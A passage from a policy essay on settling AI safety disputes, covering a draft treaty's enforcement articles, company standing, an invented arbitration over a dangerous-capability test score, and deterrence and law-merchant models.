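3. If this does not resolve the matter, the first government can ask the council to help decide it. The council can ask the treaty's technical body for documents and hold closed technical sessions.
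4. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

Under Article XII, those actions include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI facilities. Scher and colleagues chose the short deadlines hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting. They adapted the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation.

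Two provisions let companies and individuals ask questions or supply evidence, but neither lets a company bring a claim. Under Article VIII, researchers and organisations can ask the technical body whether a project counts as restricted research, or ask it to change the definition. Article X protects employees, contractors and suppliers who report violations.

If officials refused to let a company train a medical model with 5×10²² operations, Article XI would give the company no appeal. Even its government might struggle to use the procedure, because the first step is to notify another government, whereas the complaint would be about the treaty's own officials. If a Protective Action wrongly destroyed a company's data centre, the Executive Council would review the action afterwards, but neither article provides compensation for the owner.

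The draft also lacks a neutral judge for its most dangerous disputes. Inspecting a suspected site requires consensus on the Executive Council, so while the United States and China are the only members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues could fairly answer that neither country would join on other terms, and I find that persuasive. They could also fairly say that a treaty meant to prevent human extinction shouldn't wait for companies to litigate. That is a good reason to keep a refusal in force during an appeal, but it doesn't justify having no appeal.

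The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for "binding channels for dispute resolution among governments, enterprises, research institutions, and the public", arguing that existing ways of settling AI disputes are too slow and lack authority. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the paper's contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

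This would give companies a hearing, but the proposal leaves open the most difficult questions, which are how a company would consent, whether a member of the public could sue a developer in another country, and who would enforce a ruling. If a researcher in Brazil won a case against xAI, for example, an American court would need some legal basis to enforce the decision.

Neither of the two models it names resolves these questions. The WTO admits only governments. The York–Antwerp Rules, which shipping contracts adopt, set out how to share losses but do not create a tribunal. If a captain throws cargo overboard to save the ship, everyone whose property survived helps pay for what was lost. The rules could still be a useful model for one kind of AI dispute. If a cloud company shut down its service to contain an attack by escaped AI agents, the other companies it had protected could share the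 cost, provided they had agreed to this beforehand.

The following year's report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), moves away from dispute settlement. Its summary proposes cooperation in five other areas: safety evaluations, verification, incident reporting, the governance of AI agents and open models, and help for countries with less expertise. Better verification would give a future tribunal more reliable evidence, but someone would still have to decide what the evidence proved.

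Other treaty proposals could give developers more decisions to contest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends an international network of AI safety institutes with the power to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. It also acknowledges that the science of evaluating models is immature, and that rewording a test's prompts can significantly affect the results. A developer could therefore reasonably argue that an institute had paused its work because of a bad test.

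### The case against standing for firms

Companies may bring claims for strategic reasons. In April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would make tobacco companies sell cigarettes in plain packs. In February 2011 Philip Morris moved ownership of its Australian business to a company in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia, and later that year it sued under that treaty. The arbitrators sensibly dismissed the claim four years later, in December 2015, because Philip Morris had reorganised the business when it could already foresee the dispute.

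The case also led New Zealand to delay a similar law it had planned until it saw how the challenges to Australia's turned out. An AI regulator that waited four years would miss several generations of models. Developers could therefore delay rules in other countries by suing the first one to adopt a strict safety rule, even if they expected to lose.

An AI developer might also sue a rival to delay the rival's release or get hold of its documents. A tribunal could discourage this by dismissing weak claims early, making the loser pay the winner's costs, and showing sensitive documents only to independent experts. But these measures would also make honest claims riskier for small companies.

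Another objection is that standing would give companies too much control over public safety questions. They would choose which rules to challenge and could settle on terms that suited them, while people a dangerous model might harm would have no say. Alexovičová describes a similar concern about trade law, that governments are supposed to balance competing interests at home, and private claims would shift power from elected politicians to judges and favour well-organised businesses.

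Companies kept out of a tribunal can still influence a dispute. Ryu and Stone find that when another country brings a WTO case against the United States, lobbying by the American companies that would lose from a concession substantially delays a settlement. If those companies could appear before the tribunal, they would at least have to make their arguments in front of their opponents.

Alexovičová also gives arguments for private claims. Such claims would help companies that are too small to lobby effectively, and would overcome governments' reluctance to challenge foreign rules that resemble their own. That reluctance may have helped to keep disputes over AI laws out of the WTO's tribunals. But she concludes that governments are unlikely to allow private claims at the WTO for some time, and that the strongest argument against them is political, because governments would accept weaker obligations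 if any company could enforce them. An AI treaty that gives developers generous access might therefore contain weaker safety obligations.

She proposes instead that every WTO member set up a formal contact point for companies' complaints, with a transparent procedure, while governments keep the final decision. An AI treaty could go slightly further and require a government to give written reasons within 30 days if it refused to take up a developer's complaint. This would do little for a company whose government was determined to ignore it, but it would make it harder for governments to refuse quietly.

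A treaty could also give developers a narrow right to sue. They could challenge a decision about their own model, such as a refused licence, but not the safety threshold behind it. The refusal would remain in force until the tribunal ruled. Article 189 of the Law of the Sea Convention limits the Seabed Disputes Chamber in a similar way. The Chamber can decide whether the International Seabed Authority misused its powers in a particular case, but it can't strike down the Authority's rules or replace the Authority's judgement with its own.

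## One AI safety dispute taken through a forum and an arbitration

In this invented dispute, two AI developers, A and B, have signed a contract in which each promises not to release a model that passes more than 20% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test. Each of the test's 200 tasks requires the model to break into a simulated company network. B tests its new model, reports that it passed 30 tasks, or 15%, and releases it. A then runs the same tasks on the released model but prompts it more extensively, with detailed instructions, worked examples and reminders to continue when it stops early. The model passes 64 tasks, or 32%.

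The gap is much too large to be luck. But the contract doesn't specify how hard a developer must prompt its model, so both companies could be reporting their results honestly. B says the limit applies to scores obtained with the test's standard instructions, because otherwise a rival could always invent a cleverer prompt and claim a breach. A says the limit exists to protect people from hackers, who will also prompt the model as hard as they can. B may also have tried harder prompts itself, seen a high score and reported only the low one, which A can't check from the outside.

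The example assumes that Congress has authorised such contracts, because an American court might otherwise treat a promise to hold back products as an illegal restriction on output.

### Through a forum

Suppose both companies belong to a body like the Frontier Model Forum, and A raises its result there. A's engineers send B their prompts, and within days B's engineers can try them on the original model, without the filters that protect the public version. They might find a mistake in A's work, such as tasks that the model passed only because the answers were online, or they might find that A is right. This is a quick way to check A's result, and B doesn't have to show A anything confidential. But B decides what to report, so its engineers can keep quiet if they get 40%.

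A forum is also a good place to share the prompts, which are dangerous because they show how to make B's model better at hacking. But under rules like the Frontier Model Forum's, A might not be allowed to use anything it learns there in a complaint.

While the engineers work, B could block hacking requests or limit the model to customers it has vetted, though nobody in the forum could order it to. It might well do so if the 32% result worried it, because a serious attack using its model could cost it more than a few weeks of sales.

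The talks might take a week or two. In the best case, B fixes the model and the two companies agree on a standard way to prompt it. It seems at least as likely that B accepts the new method for its next model and keeps selling the current one. The other members might be happy with that, especially if their own scores also came from gentle prompting.

### Through an arbitration

Now suppose that A skips the forum and the contract sends disputes to arbitration under the rules that JAMS (2024) publishes for cases involving AI. These rules suit the example because they set out specific powers and deadlines. JAMS, which sells this service, reports that it received nearly 22,000 new cases of all kinds in 2025.

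#### An emergency order

A would probably first ask for an emergency order to suspend the release. JAMS normally appoints an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours, and the arbitrator should set a schedule within two business days. The rules do not limit how long the decision can take.

A would have to show that "immediate loss or damage" will result without the order. This could be difficult, because the companies that hackers might attack are most at risk, and A may not lose anything. The rules don't specify whose loss counts, so the contract should state that harm to the public counts. The arbitrator can also make A put up money in case the order turns out to be unjustified. A large developer could afford this, but it might stop a nonprofit from asking for the order.

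If customers can only use the model through B's servers, the arbitrator could order B to block hacking requests or take the model offline until the case ends. An order would achieve much less if B had already published the model for anyone to download.

#### Evidence

The case goes to one arbitrator unless the parties agree on more. If they can't agree on who it should be, JAMS sends them the names of at least five people with suitable technical experience. Each side can strike out two names and ranks the rest.

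Under the most distinctive rule, which covers access to AI systems, B keeps its model and sets up a secure environment where experts can examine the model and its training data but cannot take anything away. The experts could run B's prompts, A's prompts and some of their own on the same version that B tested. This would settle what the model can do much more reliably than the two companies' competing reports.

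If both sides ask, the arbitrator chooses neutral experts, and the parties normally split the cost. JAMS introduced this arrangement in June 2024. The version it had published two months earlier required the two sides to agree on the experts or accept the arbitrator's choice. Neutral experts report only on the questions the arbitrator asks, so the wording of those questions could decide the case. Experts asked whether B followed the test's instructions might answer yes, while experts asked how often a skilled attacker could make the model succeed might answer 35%. A lawyer with little knowledge of AI might not notice how much the choice of question matters.

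A would also want B's internal messages. If one of B's engineers had written "stop here, we're at 19%", that message would be strong evidence that B had deliberately stopped early. Wolters Kluwer's *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?* points out that the secure-environment rule covers AI systems and "related materials", a phrase that the rules do not define clearly. B could argue that messages about the model are related materials, so only the experts, and not A's own lawyers, could read them. The contract should rule out this interpretation.

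Each side can normally question only one of the other side's witnesses before the hearing, and A would presumably choose the engineer who ran the test. If B withholds documents, the arbitrator can hold that against B, as under the International Accord's rules.

A court could also obtain this evidence. In a copyright case, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to produce its training data for GPT-4, according to Goodwin Procter's *Arbitrating To Protect AI* (2025). The judge agreed to keep the data under seal. The JAMS rules have the advantage of applying protections from the start, so the parties don't have to argue about them separately.

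#### Secrecy

JAMS's standard protective order lets B mark trade secrets and research as "Highly Confidential". A's experts and its lawyers in the case can then see the material, but A's engineers and executives generally cannot. This is a sensible way to stop A from using the case to copy B's work.

The order also limits the parties to using the material for the case. Another rule requires them to keep the whole proceeding secret, including the award, unless the law requires disclosure or they need a court to enforce or review the award. Suppose the experts find that B's model can pass 45% of the tasks. A could not warn other developers, or the companies hackers might attack, about that finding. A could probably still publish its own 32% result, because it had that result before the case began.

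JAMS lets the parties change most of its procedures by agreement. A contract about dangerous capabilities should let either side report serious findings to the government immediately. It should also require the parties to publish a redacted award.

#### Who would win, and what

A has the better argument about the contract's purpose, since a limit on hacking ability does little good if ordinary persistence can double the score. But B's lawyers would ask how A had tested its own models. If A had also used gentle prompts, the arbitrator might conclude that both companies had always understood the limit as B does.

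If A won, the arbitrator could order B to withdraw the model until it scored 20% or less with agreed prompts. The rules allow such orders as well as awards of money. A would have trouble proving how much it had lost, so the contract should set a sum in advance. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a punishment.

### Six months against seven weeks

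These are the latest dates under the JAMS rules if nobody gets an extension. The arbitrator normally holds a preliminary conference with the parties to plan the case, and the days are counted from that conference.

| Step | Latest day |
|---|---|
| Parties finish collecting evidence about the facts | 75 |
| Parties finish collecting expert evidence | 105 |
| Hearing begins | 135 |
| Arbitrator issues the award | 165, plus the length of the hearing |

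B also has 14 days to respond to the claim, and the parties need time to choose an arbitrator before the conference, so the whole case would take at least six months and probably closer to seven. This is fast for a legal dispute. Goodwin Procter reports that in 2024 the median civil case that went to trial in federal court took more than 33 months. Wolters Kluwer is concerned that the JAMS schedule may be too short for the parties to present a novel and complex case properly.

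This timetable is very slow for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined which models had ranked highest on its capabilities index since March 2023. GPT-4 held first place for almost a year. Seventeen models then led between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. If B's model were leading when A filed its claim, the lead might change three times before the award. None of the 17 models led for more than 98 days, so even the one that led longest would have lost first place before a hearing on day 135.

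The comparison is somewhat unfair to arbitration. Epoch counts any improvement in the estimated score as a change of leader, and some of these improvements were small enough to be measurement error. Companies and hackers also keep using a model after a better one appears. A ruling after seven months could still make B pay and could settle what the 20% limit means for later models. But B would already have had the period in which its model was most valuable.

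Only the emergency procedure is fast enough to protect the public from this release. A better contract would have A and B argue before the release. It could require B to give A its score and prompts two weeks in advance, and A could then ask a neutral laboratory to repeat the test while B held the model back. To discourage A from objecting just to delay a competitor, the contract could make A pay for any test that B passed.

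### Through the forum and then an arbitration

If the companies use both procedures, the forum can settle the facts and leave the arbitrator to decide only what the contract means. Suppose the contract gives the engineers ten days to compare results. B's team runs A's prompts and also gets 32%. The companies now disagree only about whether the limit covers hard prompting, so they don't need months of expert evidence.

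The JAMS rules let the parties skip the hearing and argue in writing. The arbitrator then has 30 days after receiving all the submissions to issue an award. If the parties took three weeks to choose an arbitrator and another three to write their arguments, they could have an award about 80 days after A first complained, which is longer than seven weeks but much shorter than seven months. A could also ask for an emergency order as soon as the ten days ended, and support the request with a result that B had confirmed.

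B knows an arbitration may follow, and its lawyers might tell the engineers not to run A's prompts at all, because confirming the 32% result would help A. The JAMS rules generally keep settlement offers and a mediator's statements out of the arbitration, but they don't clearly protect what engineers tell one another in an industry forum. The contract could let either side use the test results in the arbitration, but not anything an engineer said about them, such as an admission that B should have prompted harder. It could also require B to run A's prompts within the ten days and allow the arbitrator to count a refusal against B.

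JAMS's model clause already puts mediation before arbitration. In *Pioneering Dispute Resolution*, an otherwise favourable article that JAMS republished, O'Neal and Artigliere warn that the clause sets no time limit for mediation and doesn't require the parties to keep it confidential. B could draw out mediation for three months while it kept selling its model. A ten-day limit would prevent that.

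The prospect of arbitration might also make B more willing to settle, as the prospect of a ruling seems to do in formal trade disputes. The threat of punishment gives B a reason to keep its promise, but also a reason to hide the evidence if it doesn't. Whether using both procedures works better than using either alone depends on which effect is stronger.

### When a breach would pay

A simple model shows how these two effects interact. Suppose B would gain G by breaking the agreement, and somebody would establish the breach with probability q. If that happens, B pays an award of P and, from the next period onwards, loses L per period because other developers stop cooperating with it, for instance by no longer warning it about new jailbreaks.

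B cares less about later losses than immediate ones. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a loss in the next period matters to B compared with the same loss now. The lost cooperation therefore costs B δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which adds up to δL/(1−δ). The agreement deters B when the gain is smaller than the expected cost:

G < q[P + δL/(1−δ)]

As an illustration, let G be 100, L be 10 and δ be 0.8. B's loss from the lost cooperation is then 0.8 × 10 / 0.2 = 40.

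| Procedure | q | P | Expected cost of a breach | Does it deter B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum alone | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | No |
| Arbitration alone | 0.2 | 200 | 48 | No |
| Both, and B's engineers stay open | 0.5 | 200 | 120 | Yes |
| Both, but B's engineers fear litigation | 0.3 | 200 | 72 | No |

The forum finds half of all breaches but can't punish them. With these numbers, it would fail to deter B even if it found every breach, because the expected cost would only rise to 40. Arbitration has a large penalty, but A rarely gets enough evidence to start a good case. Together they deter B as long as the engineers remain fairly open. A little caution from B's lawyers wouldn't change that, but a lot would, because the combination stops working if q falls below about 0.42.

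Even in the last row, the combination does better than either procedure alone. An expected cost of 72 isn't enough to deter this breach, but it would deter any breach worth less than 72 to B.

The contract could make up for less openness with a larger award. If q were 0.3, P would have to be about 294, nearly three times B's gain. That might be hard to get, because a court could see a sum this large as a punishment. It would probably be easier to keep cautious lawyers from holding back the engineers' test results.

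Delay also makes the award a weaker deterrent. If B expected to pay one period later, an award of 200 would be equivalent to paying 160 now. With q at 0.5, the expected cost would fall from 120 to 100, and B would lose nothing on balance by breaking the agreement.

The model leaves out the harm to everyone else. The damage from an attack on a hospital does not appear in G, P or L unless B has to pay for it, so an agreement that deters B may still be too weak to protect the public. The model also assumes that B breaks the agreement deliberately.

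### Whether breaches are mistakes or choices

Scholars of international law have long disagreed about how often governments deliberately break their promises. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. When governments fail, it is usually because the treaty is ambiguous, they lack the money or skill to comply, or changes take time. Punishment does little about these causes, and governments find it expensive and seldom use it. Chayes and Chayes instead recommended openness, technical help and discussion of what the treaty requires, an approach known as the management theory.

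George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that governments mostly comply and that punishment is rare, but thought this might be because most treaties require little. They called an agreement "deep" if it makes governments behave very differently from how they would without it. According to their enforcement theory, a deep agreement needs stronger enforcement because it creates a strong temptation to cheat.

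The invented dispute fits the management theory well at first. The contract is ambiguous about prompting, and B may simply have read it differently. B may also have lacked A's skill in prompting models, just as one of the clothing brands in Bangladesh lacked a systematic way to manage repairs. A larger award would fix neither problem and might make B test more nervously and share less. A clear rule on prompting and help from A's engineers would do more good.

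But B's ambiguous reading was also the profitable one, and the enforcement theory predicts that this will happen more often as models improve. When B's best model passed 5% of the tasks, the 20% limit did not restrict what it could sell, so a perfect record of compliance would have shown only that the limit was too high to matter. Once B's models can pass 30%, the same promise stops it from selling its best product. In the deterrence model, G has risen, so a penalty that was large enough last year may be too small now. AI developers should therefore be careful about treating early compliance as proof that informal arrangements are enough.

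B's conduct after A's complaint would help show which theory applies. A company that had made an honest mistake would probably run the new prompts and fix or restrict the model. One that refused to run them, or that had privately seen a high score, would be a case for enforcement. Nobody knows in advance which kind of company B is, so a contract has to work for both. That is a good reason to start with a short discussion among engineers and have an arbitrator available afterwards.

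### A judge without force

B might lose the arbitration and ignore the award. Courts would normally enforce it if B had assets within their reach, but A might face a developer in a country whose courts would not. In a well-known model, a judge can sometimes keep people honest without any power to enforce a ruling.

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) based the model on merchants in medieval Europe. A merchant could sell poor goods at one of the great fairs in Champagne, now in France, and never return. The "law merchant" was the merchants' own commercial code, and in the model it is also the name of the judge who applies that code.

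In the model, two traders each earn 1 if both are honest and nothing if both cheat. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, an amount called α, while the partner makes a loss. No two traders ever meet twice, and nobody can see how a new partner has behaved before, so everyone cheats. Reputation could solve the problem if all the traders knew one another's histories, but keeping everyone informed would cost too much. The judge provides just enough information, in six steps:

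1. Before a trade, each trader can pay a fee, Q, to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader whose partner cheated can pay a cost, C, to complain, but only after having paid for the check in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay an amount, J.
5. The cheat can refuse, and nobody can force payment.
6. The judge records any judgment that remains unpaid.

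Traders deal honestly only when both have checked and neither has an unpaid judgment. A cheat who refuses to pay therefore loses all honest trade in future. The system sustains itself if

(1−Q)δ/(1−δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α−1, f(C)]

Here f(J) is what it costs the loser to pay J, which can be more than J if, for example, the loser has to sell land in a hurry. The left side is the value of future honest trade after paying for the checks, and it must be at least as large as f(J), or the loser will refuse to pay. The right side requires that paying cost the loser at least as much as the extra profit from cheating, and that the judgment be large enough to make a complaint worth the victim's trouble.

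Milgrom and colleagues give an example that satisfies the condition, in which cheating earns 3, a check costs 0.5, a complaint costs 1, and half the value of any payment is lost in transfer. With δ at 0.8, future trade is worth 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 2, which equals the extra profit from cheating. If the traders met less often or cared less about the future, the system would collapse.

The judge in this model is always right and normally honest. The model also covers a judge who threatens to ruin honest traders' reputations unless they pay bribes, and the system in the model can survive some of these threats.

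Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, is surprised by how little information the system needs. People only have to know whether a trader has an unpaid judgment, not the trader's full history. The record also lets a trader who cheated start again by paying the judgment.

An AI version could be a public register of awards that developers had not obeyed. Large customers, insurers and cloud providers could check it before doing business with B. Each would have to decide for itself how to respond, because an agreed boycott could break antitrust law. The register would only need to state that B had not complied with an award, without revealing anything about its model. But JAMS's confidentiality rule would normally prevent even this, so the contract would have to allow the disclosure.

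The register alone would not deter B in the invented dispute. With the illustrative numbers above, future cooperation is worth 40 to B. If no court could enforce the award, B would pay up to 40 to stay in good standing, but would rather lose the cooperation than pay 200. A breach could therefore cost B at most 40, and with q at 0.5 the expected cost is 20, the same as with the forum alone. The register would help more if it also made customers leave, which would raise L. To deter B without a court, L would have to be more than 50 instead of 10.

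A more basic difference is that breaches are harder to identify in AI than in the model. The medieval trader knows when a partner has cheated, and the judge can establish it without error for a fixed cost. A had to run 200 tasks just to suspect a breach, and an arbitrator would still have to decide what counted as one.

The history behind the model is disputed too. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) found that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and by the 1170s they had appointed special wardens for the fairs. By the 1260s these wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Foreign merchants could also use the towns' own courts, which competed for their business.

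This removes the best-known example of the system working in practice, though it does not make the mathematics wrong. Like the model's judge, the wardens did threaten exclusion. In the 1280s, they threatened to ban all the people of Artois from the fairs after a toll-keeper there imprisoned a merchant on his way to them. But the wardens were officials of a ruler with courts and prisons, and a register of disobeyed AI awards would not be backed by either.
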